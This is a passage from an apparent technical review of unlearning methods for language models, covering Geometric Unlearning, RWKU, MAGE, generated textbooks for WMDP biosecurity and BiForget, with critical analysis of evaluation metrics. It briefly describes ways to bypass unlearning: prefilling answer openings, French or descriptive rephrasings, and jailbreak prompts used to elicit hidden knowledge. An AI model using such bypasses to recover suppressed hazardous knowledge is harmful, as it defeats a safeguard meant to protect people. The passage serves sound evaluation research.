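Tan and colleagues tested Geometric Unlearning mainly on TOFU, where they could compare it with methods that train on the original questions and answers. Each model had learned about TOFU's 200 fictitious authors and then had to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Geometric Unlearning used the authors' names, the reference prompts and the synthetic prompts instead of the original data. All the scores come from the same software framework, which Dorna, Mekala and colleagues introduced in *OpenUnlearning* (2025).

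Earlier sections describe three of the competing methods, gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. SimNPO is a version of NPO that needs no frozen copy of the model. UN-DIAL lowers the model's scores for the correct tokens and trains the model to match the adjusted scores.

### Forgetting twenty authors

Two of the scores measure how much of the forgotten answers a model can still produce. Forget ROUGE applies to the model's reply to a plain question, and is the share of words in the correct answer that the reply contains in the same order. Extraction strength measures what the model can complete once the tester supplies the beginning of the correct answer. If the answer has n tokens and the model needs the first k before it produces the rest exactly, then

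extraction strength = 1 − k/n

If the model can finish a 20-token answer only after seeing the first 15 tokens, the extraction strength is 1 − 15/20 = 0.25. Lower is better for both scores, at least down to the level of a model that never learned the answers. The table gives the results for forgetting 20 authors.

| Method | Extraction strength, LLaMA2-7B | Forget ROUGE, LLaMA2-7B | Model utility, LLaMA2-7B | Extraction strength, LLaMA3.2-1B | Forget ROUGE, LLaMA3.2-1B | Model utility, LLaMA3.2-1B |
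|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.027 | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| GradDiff | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.617 | 0.077 | 0.347 | 0.436 |
| NPO | 0.141 | 0.500 | 0.540 | 0.099 | 0.248 | 0.418 |
| SimNPO | 0.110 | 0.432 | 0.553 | 0.054 | 0.398 | 0.423 |
| UN-DIAL | 0.032 | 0.276 | 0.518 | 0.046 | 0.295 | 0.560 |
| RMU | 0.027 | 0.097 | 0.030 | 0.062 | 0.358 | 0.448 |
| Geometric Unlearning | 0.114 | 0.058 | 0.598 | 0.172 | 0.060 | 0.577 |

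On the larger model, GradDiff did better than Geometric Unlearning on all three measures. Tan and colleagues write that their method matches the strongest competitors at suppressing the target. That is roughly true for forget ROUGE, but on extraction strength only NPO did worse. Geometric Unlearning preserved utility much better than most of the other methods, without using any facts about the authors.

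On the smaller model, Geometric Unlearning had the highest utility and the second-lowest forget ROUGE, but also the highest extraction strength in the table. The method trains the model toward refusal, and a refusal shares few words with the correct answer, so forget ROUGE is low whether or not the answer is still stored in the model. The test for extraction strength bypasses the refusal by supplying the opening words of the answer, and the model then often completes the sentence, which fits suppression of the knowledge better than its removal.

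For comparison, *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an extraction strength of 0.060 and a utility of 0.593 for a LLaMA3.2-1B model retrained without the 20 authors. Geometric Unlearning came close to that utility, but its extraction strength was nearly three times as high.

Its forget ROUGE, by contrast, was far lower than a model that had never learned the data would score. In *Cascade* (2026), the same kind of model scored 0.404 after retraining without two of the fictitious authors. In *TOFU* (2024), where Maini, Feng and colleagues introduced the benchmark, Llama-2-7B scored 0.364 before any training on it. Much of this overlap comes from words repeated from the question, but *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) also found that retrained models often gave correct answers, presumably because the fictitious authors resemble one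 another.

Dorna and colleagues tested 12 measures of a model's knowledge. They trained 60 models, half with the facts in the forget set and half without, and checked how well each measure separated the two groups. They also checked whether low results stayed low after further training or after the weights were stored at lower precision. Extraction strength ranked first, with an overall rating of 0.85 out of 1, compared with 0.70 for ROUGE. Geometric Unlearning therefore looks best on ROUGE, one of the less reliable measures, and worst on extraction strength, the most reliable.

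Tan and colleagues also classified the smaller model's replies. Geometric Unlearning produced refusals, gradient ascent produced blank replies, and the other five methods produced substitutes, meaning fluent but unrelated content. A fluency score, which is low for gibberish, was 0.765 for Geometric Unlearning, compared with 0.855 for the original model and 0.285 after gradient ascent. Two of the methods that produced substitutes, NPO and SimNPO, scored higher than the original model (0.949 and 0.896).

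A related score, exact memorization, is the fraction of tokens in the correct answer that match the model's top prediction when it is given all the preceding tokens. It fell from 0.974 to 0.524 with Geometric Unlearning, about as low as with UN-DIAL (0.515) and lower than with NPO (0.630). A model could predict some of these tokens without knowing anything about the author, so the score should not fall to zero.

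### Similarity to a retrained model

PrivLeak measures whether an attacker could tell that the forgotten text was once in the training data. The attack, called membership inference, gives each text a score for how familiar it seems to the model. The tester compares forget-set examples with a holdout set of similar examples that the model never saw, which Dorna and colleagues generated in the same way as the original TOFU data. The result is the AUC, the probability that a random forget example looks more familiar than a random holdout example. PrivLeak then compares the unlearned model with a retrained one:

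PrivLeak = 100 × (AUC_retrained − AUC_unlearned) / (1 − AUC_retrained)

Tan and colleagues print a different formula, but their reported values fit the one given here. Zero means the two models are equally exposed to the attack. A negative value means forget examples still look too familiar, and a positive value means they look too unfamiliar.

On LLaMA2-7B, with 20 authors forgotten, Geometric Unlearning had a PrivLeak of −1.5, the closest to zero of any method. GradDiff, which beat it on the three earlier measures, had a PrivLeak of 63. GradDiff's AUC was 0.009, meaning the forgotten examples almost always looked less familiar than text the model was never trained on, and an attacker could identify them from that alone.

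Tan and colleagues also treat an AUC of 0.5, the value expected from guessing, as ideal. Their figures imply that the retrained 7B model had an AUC of about 0.39, probably because the forget and holdout sets differ slightly in difficulty. A method's AUC can therefore be close to 0.5 but far from the retrained model's, or the reverse. On the 1B model, Geometric Unlearning's AUC of 0.520 was close to 0.5 but far from the retrained model's AUC of about 0.38, so its PrivLeak was −22.3.

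Forget quality instead compares how strongly the unlearned and retrained models favour correct answers over wrong ones. For each forget question, the tester divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased correct answer, after adjusting for length. This truth ratio is low when the model favours the correct answer. If the wrong answers average 0.1 and the correct one gets 0.4, the ratio is 0.25. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two models' truth ratios. Forget quality is the p-value for this gap, and a value above 0.05 again counts as a pass.

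The table shows how Geometric Unlearning performed on requests of different sizes. The last column is calculated from the p-values and the number of questions (20 per author).

| Model and authors forgotten | Extraction strength | Forget ROUGE | Model utility | PrivLeak | Forget quality | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, 2 authors | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.611 | −40.3 | 0.165 | 0.25 |
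| LLaMA2-7B, 10 authors | 0.069 | 0.051 | 0.591 | 28.3 | 0.002 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA2-7B, 20 authors | 0.114 | 0.058 | 0.598 | −1.5 | 0.0000006 | 0.19 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, 2 authors | 0.083 | 0.100 | 0.578 | 6.6 | 0.579 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, 10 authors | 0.104 | 0.037 | 0.511 | 1.1 | 0.052 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA3.2-1B, 20 authors | 0.172 | 0.060 | 0.577 | −22.3 | 0.0000007 | 0.19 |

Forget quality falls sharply as the request grows, but the underlying gap between the answer probabilities of the unlearned model and a retrained one is noticeable at every size and hardly changes. As with GUARD-IT, larger requests make the test stricter. A gap must reach about 0.30 to be significant with 40 questions (two authors), but only about 0.10 with 400 (20 authors). Passing on two authors is therefore weak evidence that the model resembles a retrained one, and failing on 20 doesn't mean that the method works much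 worse on large requests.

No other method passed the test on 20 authors either. Geometric Unlearning had the highest forget quality on the 7B model, but SimNPO (0.00005) and NPO (0.00007) scored higher than it on the 1B model. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) moves forget quality to an appendix because it considers the metric highly sensitive.

Forget quality can also mislead about what a model remembers. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to try to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forget two authors. Forget quality rose from about 10⁻²¹ to 10⁻⁵, but in the examples they show, the model still reproduced the original answers word for word. When they calculated the score with the original answers instead of paraphrases, it was about 10⁻³¹. An increase in forget quality is weak evidence of forgetting if the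 score is still far below 0.05.

PrivLeak was unstable as well. On the 7B model it went from −40.3 for two authors to 28.3 and then −1.5 for 20 authors, so the near-zero final result may be partly due to chance. The value for two authors also seems inconsistent with the AUC of 0.858 that Tan and colleagues report for the same model, which implies a PrivLeak of about −71. Even so, among the methods that left the model usable, Geometric Unlearning had the PrivLeak closest to zero in five of the six combinations of model and request size, and SimNPO did better in the sixth. Dorna and colleagues caution against relying on membership inference alone, because these scores changed a lot when they trained the models further or stored them at lower precision.

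Geometric Unlearning's clearer strength is its consistency on the other measures. On the 7B model, its utility stayed between 0.591 and 0.611, and its forget ROUGE never exceeded 0.127. GradDiff was excellent at unlearning 20 authors, but its forget ROUGE was 0.446 with ten authors, and its utility fell to 0.374 with two.

### Giving other methods the same prompts

In the main comparison, Geometric Unlearning differed from its competitors in both training signal and data, so Tan and colleagues also ran competitors on its synthetic prompts. With these prompts, RMU evidently removed very little knowledge from the 1B model, since extraction strength was 0.696, compared with 0.062 when RMU used the original data and 0.172 for Geometric Unlearning.

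This shows that feeding the synthetic prompts to an existing method is not enough. It is weaker evidence that a refusal target works better than a random one. In the version of RMU that Dorna and colleagues describe, the forget loss covers only the tokens of the answer. If Tan and colleagues used this version with their placeholder answers, RMU acted on little more than the words "Not sure." and did not act on the tokens around the name, where Geometric Unlearning applies its losses. A fairer comparison would use an RMU variant that pushes the hidden states around the name toward a random point.

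LUNAR is a closer relative, because it also moves hidden states toward those that precede a refusal. Tan and colleagues tested it on LLaMA2-7B.

| Method and data | Extraction strength | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| LUNAR, original data | 0.127 | 0.513 |
| LUNAR, original data without a retain set | 0.268 | 0.010 |
| LUNAR, synthetic data | 0.174 | 0.312 |
| Geometric Unlearning, synthetic data | 0.114 | 0.598 |

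LUNAR's utility fell by 0.2 when it used synthetic instead of original data, so prompts about invented people seem to be a poor substitute for its real retain set. Geometric Unlearning may work better with these prompts because it protects word probabilities instead of hidden states. It also changes more of the network than LUNAR, which changes a single matrix, and earlier tests by Zhai and colleagues suggest that LUNAR performs poorly with 20 authors even when it has the original data. The comparison supports Geometric Unlearning as a whole but doesn't show which of these differences matters most.

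### Removing one part at a time

Tan and colleagues removed parts of the loss while making LLaMA2-7B forget ten authors.

| Version | Extraction strength | Forget ROUGE | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.069 | 0.051 | 0.591 |
| Without the centroid-pull loss | 0.192 | 0.277 | 0.597 |
| Without the fold-back loss | 0.372 | 0.391 | 0.603 |
| Without the background and retain losses | 0.008 | 0.045 | 0.201 |

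Both unlearning losses contribute. The fold-back loss contributes more, but this may be because the implementation replaces it with two other terms, so the experiment doesn't establish that the benefit comes from controlling the direction of the deviation.

Removing the background and retain losses, which protect other behaviour, reduced utility by two thirds. The experiment removed both together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. Tan and colleagues present LUNAR's collapse without retain data as a weakness of that method, but Geometric Unlearning also depends on such data. Its advantage is that the data can describe invented people.

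Using more reference prompts helps up to a point. On the 1B model, again with ten authors to forget, two reference prompts gave a forget ROUGE of 0.151 and a utility of 0.335. Ten gave 0.058 and 0.508, and 20 gave 0.035 and 0.515. Two prompts are too few to define the four-dimensional subspace that the method normally uses, and their average depends heavily on the wording of each. These runs vary the number of reference prompts but not the kind, so it is unclear whether prompts that lead to ordinary answers would work just as well.

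Tan and colleagues also varied the number of synthetic prompts per name from 10 to 40, with an equal number of retain prompts. Ten prompts left extraction strength relatively high. Thirty gave the best balance between forgetting and utility, while 40 strengthened forgetting further but noticeably reduced utility. The recommended 20 to 30 prompts per name total 400 to 600 for 20 authors, at least as many as the 400 questions in the original forget set. The method therefore reduces the disclosure of private facts more than it reduces the amount of training text.

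The choice of layers had one of the largest effects. With 20 authors to forget, applying the losses to the first layer, the first five layers or a middle layer of the 1B model left extraction strength at about 0.50, even after 40 passes through the data. Using the last layer lowered it to 0.182, the last two to 0.172, and the last five to 0.165. Utility was slightly lower with these late layers (0.568 to 0.579) than with the earlier ones (0.588 to 0.591). Using the last five layers took 35 passes, compared with 22 for the last layer alone.

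Tan and colleagues explain this by the fact that late layers influence the output most directly. This explanation is plausible, and it makes the method more like an output-level method than its description suggests. RMU, by contrast, works best in early layers. A method that works only in late layers may leave most of the earlier processing of a fact intact.

### Aliases and misspelled names

Someone who asks for deletion may appear in a model's training data under several names. Tan and colleagues tested the effect of building the synthetic prompts around the wrong name, using the usual questions to evaluate the models.

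| Name used in training | Extraction strength | Forget ROUGE | PrivLeak | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 0.172 | 0.060 | −22.3 | 0.577 |
| Misspelled name | 0.315 | 0.352 | −41.7 | 0.575 |
| Alias | 0.389 | 0.415 | −67.3 | 0.571 |

Training on an alias mostly failed to suppress answers about the correct name. Training on the correct name worked much better on questions that used an alias, with an extraction strength of 0.192 and a forget ROUGE of 0.113. On paraphrased questions, the scores were 0.127 and 0.095. The method therefore depends on having the correct name during training, but doesn't need an exact match in users' questions.

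TOFU is a favourable setting for such a test. Maini and colleagues told GPT-4 to include the author's full name in every question, so the questions nearly always contain the name that triggers the unlearning. One exception, quoted by Cho and colleagues, asks for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. Questions that describe a person and ask who it is matter for privacy, but Geometric Unlearning has no name to respond to until the model produces it. Fictitious authors also have no established pen names or nicknames, so the aliases were presumably invented for the test. A real alias could have its own facts attached to it in the training data.

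### Other models and personal data

Geometric Unlearning also worked on models other than the two main ones. After Tan and colleagues adjusted the number of dimensions in the subspace, it substantially lowered extraction strength and forget ROUGE on Qwen2-7B-Instruct and preserved most of the model's utility. On a Llama model with 13 billion parameters, forget ROUGE was 0.185 after forgetting ten authors and 0.127 after forgetting 20, and performance on the remaining data declined moderately. LLaMA2-7B scored 0.051 and 0.058, so the larger model did worse on this measure.

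In a larger test, the researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to forget 20% of the data. Accuracy on the forget set fell steadily, while accuracy on the retained data dropped at first and then partly recovered. Tan and colleagues attribute the recovery to the losses that compare the model with its frozen copy, which grow as the two diverge and so push the model back toward the copy more strongly. The smaller model had a larger and more lasting drop, and the larger one needed more training.

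Tan and colleagues first trained LLaMA3.2-1B and LLaMA3.1-8B on UnlearnPII, a benchmark of personal details, then applied unlearning methods to 1%, 5% or 10% of the records. Gradient ascent and RMU suppressed the details strongly but greatly reduced utility. Geometric Unlearning kept utility comparatively high and suppressed the details more than most competing methods, though not always as much as the most aggressive ones. These results agree with those on TOFU, but in both tests the models had only recently learned what they had to forget.

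### A relearning test

To test whether the knowledge could return, Tan and colleagues trained the unlearned 1B models on 20% of the forget data for 30 passes. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. Forget ROUGE rose by 0.13 after Geometric Unlearning, compared with 0.05 after RMU and 0.25 to 0.31 after NPO, UN-DIAL, SimNPO and GradDiff. It did not change after gradient ascent, because that method had already ruined the model.

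The smaller rise is only weak evidence of an advantage over four of the methods, because ROUGE can again be low when a model refuses to answer, even if it still has the knowledge. If the models started from the scores for 20 authors, Geometric Unlearning rose from 0.06 to about 0.19, still well below the 0.4 or so scored by a model that was not trained on those authors. The model presumably went on refusing many questions. This suggests that the refusals were fairly persistent, but it doesn't show how much knowledge the model still had. Extraction strength would have been a more informative measure.

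A retrained model would also have been a useful comparison, since any model can learn something from 30 passes through a fifth of the answers. *Distance Is Not Enough* includes this control, and the extraction strength of its retrained 1B model rose only from 0.060 to 0.071 after further training on forget data. Tan and colleagues describe their test as small-scale and accept that some of the suppressed behaviour is recoverable.

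### Tuning and test conditions

The competitors might have done better with more tuning. Tan and colleagues ran them mostly with default settings, whereas Dorna and colleagues gave each method 27 tuning trials on the same benchmark and model size. In the tuned comparison with 20 authors, SimNPO kept all of the original model's utility and NPO kept 99%, on a scale that also counts fluency. Both lost about 30% in the tests by Tan and colleagues, who set SimNPO's β parameter to 0.5. Dorna and colleagues had tried only 3.5 and 4.5.

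The tests of forgetting two authors show another sign of poor tuning. Tan and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold for nearly all methods because small requests had been harder to unlearn. On the 1B model, NPO, SimNPO and RMU then lost more utility when forgetting two authors than when forgetting 20. RMU's utility was 0.366 with two and 0.448 with 20. A smaller request should do less damage, so the learning rate was probably too high for these methods. Geometric Unlearning's utility lead over them is therefore uncertain, although they would still need the original answers even with better tuning.

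The 1B results need particular caution because *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) found that models of this size perform poorly on TOFU even before unlearning and often forget too much. Many of the experiments on Geometric Unlearning's design, including those on layers, names and relearning, used only the 1B model. Even the largest model tested, with 13 billion parameters, is small by current standards.

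Maini and colleagues designed TOFU to imitate the case of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. The facts come from one source, in one format, and the models learned them in five passes through the data. A real person's details are often more scattered, and a model may connect them to things other than the person's name. Dorna and colleagues say that the standard TOFU evaluation also reuses the questions from training, which can inflate scores.

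All four forgetting scores also depend on the original answers, a retrained model or both. A developer who has only a name can run the training but cannot calculate any of these scores, so would need another way to choose the number of prompts, the layers and when to stop training.

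## Experiments with synthetic text or only a name

The prompts for Geometric Unlearning contain no facts about the target. Most other researchers who work without the original training data use a language model to write about the target, and some search large text collections for related passages. How much they lose by using these substitutes depends at least as much on the unlearning method as on the target.

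### Famous people, with no text supplied

*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) was the first large test of unlearning methods without a forget set or a retain set. Each method receives only a model and a target, such as "Stephen King". The targets are the 200 people with the most Wikipedia page views from a ranking of famous names.

GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia pages, and only those that LLaMA3-8B could answer were kept and then checked by hand. The 13,131 questions about the targets consist of 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 plain questions, and 6,984 questions designed to get around the unlearning in nine ways, for example by asking in French or by describing the person and asking for the name. Another 11,379 questions test neighbouring knowledge. For example, after unlearning Stephen King, a model should no longer be able to answer who wrote *The Shining*, but should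 still be able to answer who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

Jin and colleagues unlearned 100 people one at a time and averaged the results. They had no forget set, so they had each model write descriptions of the person and trained on those. For gradient ascent, they also tried passages from the person's Wikipedia page. The forget and neighbour scores below are ROUGE scores, in percent. Factuality is a score on general trivia questions.

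| Method | LLaMA3-8B: forget (lower is better) | LLaMA3-8B: neighbours | LLaMA3-8B: factuality | Phi-3 Mini: forget (lower is better) | Phi-3 Mini: neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.6 | 90.7 | 53.5 | 51.8 | 58.3 |
| Gradient ascent, Wikipedia text | 41.4 | 68.1 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 54.6 |
| Gradient ascent, model's own text | 41.9 | 79.0 | 52.5 | 21.6 | 50.2 |
| NPO, model's own text | 26.2 | 72.6 | 41.2 | 23.8 | 51.3 |
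| Training to prefer invented facts (DPO) | 41.9 | 55.2 | 25.8 | 26.6 | 40.1 |
| Refusal tuning | 33.1 | 67.4 | 59.3 | 51.7 | 58.8 |
| Instruction to act as if ignorant | 12.8 | 55.7 | 48.2 | 36.0 | 54.0 |
| Control vector | 34.8 | 42.6 | 17.9 | – | – |

Gradient ascent worked better with the model's own text than with Wikipedia pages on both Phi-3 and LLaMA3. On Phi-3, the model's own text caused much more forgetting and slightly more damage to neighbouring knowledge. On LLaMA3, it caused about the same amount of forgetting and far less damage. Jin and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia pages contain a lot of irrelevant material, whereas a model's own descriptions are closer to the knowledge stored in the model. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and the two kinds of text also differ in style.

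Wikipedia text had a much larger effect than the model's own text on one measure, the model's loss on passages about the target. This loss should be high if the model has forgotten the passages, because it should then predict them badly. On LLaMA3, the loss rose from 227 to 259 after training on the model's own text and to 1,641 after training on Wikipedia. Part of the rise after training on Wikipedia was general damage, because the loss on unrelated passages also more than tripled. After training on its own descriptions, the model could no longer answer many of the questions, but it predicted passages about the person almost as well as before.

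The control vector was the only representation-level method in the test. Like the steering vector that preceded RMU, it was made by comparing hidden states for expert and novice prompts. Jin and colleagues applied it while the model was running. The vector cut the forget score by more than half, but it also cut the neighbour score by more than half and the factuality score by two thirds. NPO lowered the forget score further and did much less damage. Jin and colleagues describe no gate, so the vector presumably affected every prompt, as in the ungated version of GUARD-IT that reduced a model's utility to zero. The result is therefore weak evidence about methods that train the weights to shift hidden states only on the target.

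Refusal tuning worked mainly on plain questions. On LLaMA3, it lowered the score on plain questions from 76.4 to 13.4, but it lowered the score on fill-in-the-blank sentences only from 85.9 to 72.7. The model had learned to decline questions but could still complete most of the same facts.

Forgetting several people at once was much harder. When Jin and colleagues tried to make LLaMA3 forget 10 to 50 people at once, neither NPO nor DPO could remove them without harming other knowledge. Gradient ascent began to ruin the model at 30 people, while refusal tuning remained stable. In another test, they trained only four adjacent layers at a time, and training the early layers gave the best forgetting without affecting neighbouring knowledge. Tan and colleagues found that Geometric Unlearning instead needs late layers.

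### Turning a name into questions

*From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MAGE, a method that also starts with a name but produces more focused text than a description. MAGE queries the model about the person many times and counts how often each related item, such as a song or a place, comes up. Items that appear often enough become starting points for further questions. The answers form a network of associations, with stronger links between items that the model tends to mention together.

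MAGE then turns the links into questions whose answer is the target, such as "Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?" The unlearning loss acts only on the answer, here "Taylor Swift". Links that do not involve the target provide questions about neighbouring knowledge, which the model should still be able to answer.

On RWKU, gradient ascent with MAGE's questions lowered the forget score from 0.68 to 0.54, compared with 0.60 for questions that GPT-4 wrote from Wikipedia. The comparison is fair because both left the neighbour score at 0.64, although MAGE's questions did more damage to general trivia knowledge (from 0.41 to 0.30, compared with 0.37 for the Wikipedia questions). With NPO, MAGE's questions lowered the forget score to 0.33, while the Wikipedia questions barely changed it. But MAGE's questions also lowered the neighbour score from 0.69 to 0.40 and the trivia score to 0.17, so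 much of their apparent advantage with NPO comes from damaging the model's knowledge more broadly.

### Generated textbooks

When the topic to be unlearned is broad, a language model can write text that covers the whole field. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini a single term, such as "biosecurity", and had it name ten subfields. For each subfield, the model listed 20 points for each of four audiences, from elementary-school pupils to PhD students, or 800 points in total. It then wrote five short textbook chapters on every point. The researchers split the 4,000 chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest as the forget set.

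They compared this text with the papers that experts had chosen for WMDP and with two substitutes that were easier to produce: a list of key facts that GPT-4o-mini wrote when given only the topic, and passages that it picked out of two large text collections. They tested each forget set with RMU and two other methods. Representation Rerouting (RR) turns the hidden states on forget text away from their original direction, and ELM works mainly on word probabilities. The table shows percent accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing would give 25.

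| Model and method | Before | Expert-chosen papers | Textbooks | Filtered passages | Key facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, RMU | 67.5 | 30.9 | 30.9 | 31.7 | 45.7 |
| Mistral-7B, RR | 67.5 | 28.0 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Mistral-7B, ELM | 67.5 | 32.3 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 52.2 |
| Llama3-8B, RMU | 71.0 | 27.8 | 49.2 | 56.7 | 71.2 |
| Llama3-8B, RR | 71.0 | 29.2 | 37.7 | 26.8 | 67.2 |
| Llama3-8B, ELM | 71.0 | 56.7 | 45.0 | 39.6 | 51.3 |

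Zhu and colleagues call the textbooks comparable to the expert-chosen papers. This is roughly true on Mistral, but on Llama3, accuracy after RMU was 49.2% with the textbooks and 27.8% with the papers. Filtered passages sometimes produced lower accuracy than textbooks, but they did much more damage to general knowledge. With RR on Llama3, they reduced the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.8% to 42.7%, while textbooks reduced it to 58.1%.

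These figures are also somewhat optimistic for every forget set, because Zhu and colleagues tried many settings and averaged the three best, chosen partly by accuracy on the WMDP questions. Someone who wants to remove a new topic may have no such questions for choosing settings.

The choice of text mattered less for computer security. Textbooks matched the expert-chosen text to within three points in five of the six combinations of model and method, and on Mistral even the list of key facts worked well with RMU and RR. Text collected by people is not always better. When Zhu and colleagues used RMU with an existing forget set of write-ups from hacking competitions, Mistral's score on school mathematics problems fell from 50.2% to 4.5%.

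Generated text worked better than the original text in a test on the Harry Potter novels. Applying RMU to Llama3 with excerpts from the novels lowered accuracy on questions about the books from 75.6% to 36.8%, but it also lowered the mathematics score from 75.3% to 20.6%. Generated textbooks about Harry Potter lowered accuracy to 26.2% and left the mathematics score at 73.3%. This is probably because much of a novel is ordinary English narrative, and pushing the hidden states on it toward a random point disrupts ordinary English too. By contrast, a textbook about the novels mentions characters and plot in almost every sentence.

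Variety in the text may help. Without the list of points for each audience, GPT-4o-mini repeated itself more, and a combined score for forgetting and general ability fell from 17.8 to 13.5 for biosecurity but did not change for cybersecurity.

### Text written by the target model

GPT-4o-mini may write about things the target model doesn't know and omit things it does know. When Zhu and colleagues had Mistral write the textbooks instead, the results with RR were as good or better. Llama3 did worse with its own biosecurity textbooks than with those by GPT-4o-mini.

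*From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces BiForget, which relies entirely on text from the target model, although GPT-5 supplied the prompt templates. The model first lists concepts or characters from the topic and writes about each of them. To find knowledge that ordinary prompts miss, BiForget then uses jailbreak prompts and also has the model write questions and answers. It keeps the questions and answers in which even the least likely tokens have a high probability, a sign of memorisation. BiForget stops generating text once new text adds little variety.

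Xu and colleagues tested BiForget on Llama3-8B, again with WMDP. The first two columns of results should be low and the last one high.

| Method and forget set | Biology | Computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 71.1 | 47.2 | 63.8 |
| RMU, expert-chosen text | 28.4 | 26.3 | 59.1 |
| RMU, textbooks | 33.0 | 27.2 | 45.0 |
| RMU, BiForget | 26.5 | 28.6 | 62.7 |
| ELM, expert-chosen text | 32.2 | 27.1 | 61.6 |
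| ELM, textbooks | 60.2 | 45.3 | 60.1 |
| ELM, BiForget | 29.3 | 33.9 | 57.3 |

For biology, BiForget did slightly better than the expert-chosen text while using less than half as much text. For computer security it did worse, particularly with ELM. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker knowledge of the subject, which limits what it can write. Weaker knowledge also leaves less to forget, which makes this limit less of a problem, but a model may well recognise the right answer to a multiple-choice question on something it could never have written about.

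The two teams got very different results with textbooks. Using the same model and the same kind of text, Zhu and colleagues measured a biology accuracy of 49.2% after unlearning with RMU, while Xu and colleagues measured 33.0%. With ELM, Zhu and colleagues measured 45.0% and Xu and colleagues 60.2%. Differences in tuning therefore had effects as large as many of the differences between forget sets, so a lead of a few points for one kind of text is weak evidence that it works better.

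On the Harry Potter novels, Xu and colleagues did not find the clear advantage for generated text that Zhu and colleagues had reported. They applied output-level methods to a model trained on the books. Plain gradient ascent and NPO destroyed the model's other knowledge with every forget set. When they added a loss to gradient ascent that keeps the model close to its original predictions, the novels removed slightly more knowledge of the books than BiForget's text did (a remaining score of 10.1 against 14.8), but BiForget's text preserved more of the other knowledge (20.7 against 12.0). Both preservation scores are poor compared with a retrained model's 74.5.

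BiForget also has a version for single facts, which rephrases the original statements. The rephrasing makes unlearning less dependent on exact wording, but a developer must already have the statements.

### Damaged, reduced and badly matched text

The exact wording of a forget set may not matter much if a rough description of a topic can replace expert-chosen papers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets*, tested this by altering the WMDP biology papers before running RMU on Zephyr-7B. Accuracy was 63.9% before unlearning and 32.3% after unlearning with the intact text. It was 33.8% after unlearning with a random 30% of the tokens in every paper masked, and 31.4% with papers that a model had paraphrased. Masking more than 30% of the tokens noticeably weakened forgetting.

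Wang and colleagues also had a model rewrite the papers with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. A strong watermark ruins the prose (one sample reads "Peptids is like very important for signal thing"), but RMU with such text still lowered accuracy to 37.6%. They conclude that forgetting depends on a small number of important terms, and RMU worked about as well when they trained on those terms alone.

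A small part of the text can also be enough. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, used RMU with a random 5% of the same papers and got an accuracy of 28.0%, compared with 30.5% for the full set. MMLU was less than one point lower. Smaller sets need more training, however: RMU normally passes through the text once, but a random 1% took more than 70 passes to have the same effect. Training on only the technical terms from the papers, in their original order, produced most of the forgetting after 300 passes.

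Pal and colleagues suspect that the papers in these test beds repeat one another, which makes unlearning look easier than it is. A few papers can represent a field because they share its vocabulary, but facts about a person overlap less. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, making a model forget some of these facts did not make it forget the rest. Forgetting may also be less durable with smaller sets. In some tests with NPO, models that had unlearned with a small set recovered the knowledge faster when Pal and colleagues trained them on unrelated mathematics problems.

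Unlearning can still fail when the text used for it contains the right words but also much else. Jha and colleagues also ran RMU and UN-DIAL on their search results for songs and books, and on the exact passages for comparison. The table shows the results for RMU, averaged over three models.

| Forget text for RMU | Fewer recitable passages, chosen works | Fewer recitable passages, other works | Change on general tests, in points |
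|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, first corpus | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Keyword search, second corpus | 37.4% | 48.2% | −20.5 |
| Search for exact matches | 34.8% | 44.3% | −17.6 |
| The passages themselves | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

With RMU, replacing the actual passages with search results halved the forgetting and at least doubled the damage to general abilities. Search results include a lot of unrelated text, and RMU pushes the hidden states for all of this text toward its random target. The forget sets also differed in size, which may explain part of the difference.

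The choice of unlearning method made an even larger difference than the choice of text. Using the search results from the first corpus, SimNPO removed 10.5% of the recitable passages from the chosen works and UN-DIAL removed 98.2%, but UN-DIAL also removed 83.5% of those from other works. Every combination of method and text that strongly suppressed the chosen works also affected the others, even when it used the exact passages, so better search alone would not have solved the problem.

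### Doing without a retain set

SHRED (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) is an output-level method that needs forget text but no retain set. It uses parts of the forget text to preserve the model's other abilities. In the sentence "Rajeev Majumdar was born on June 9, 1951", the date is specific to this person, while "was born on" is ordinary English. Even a model that has memorised the sentence usually gives the specific tokens a lower probability than the ordinary ones.

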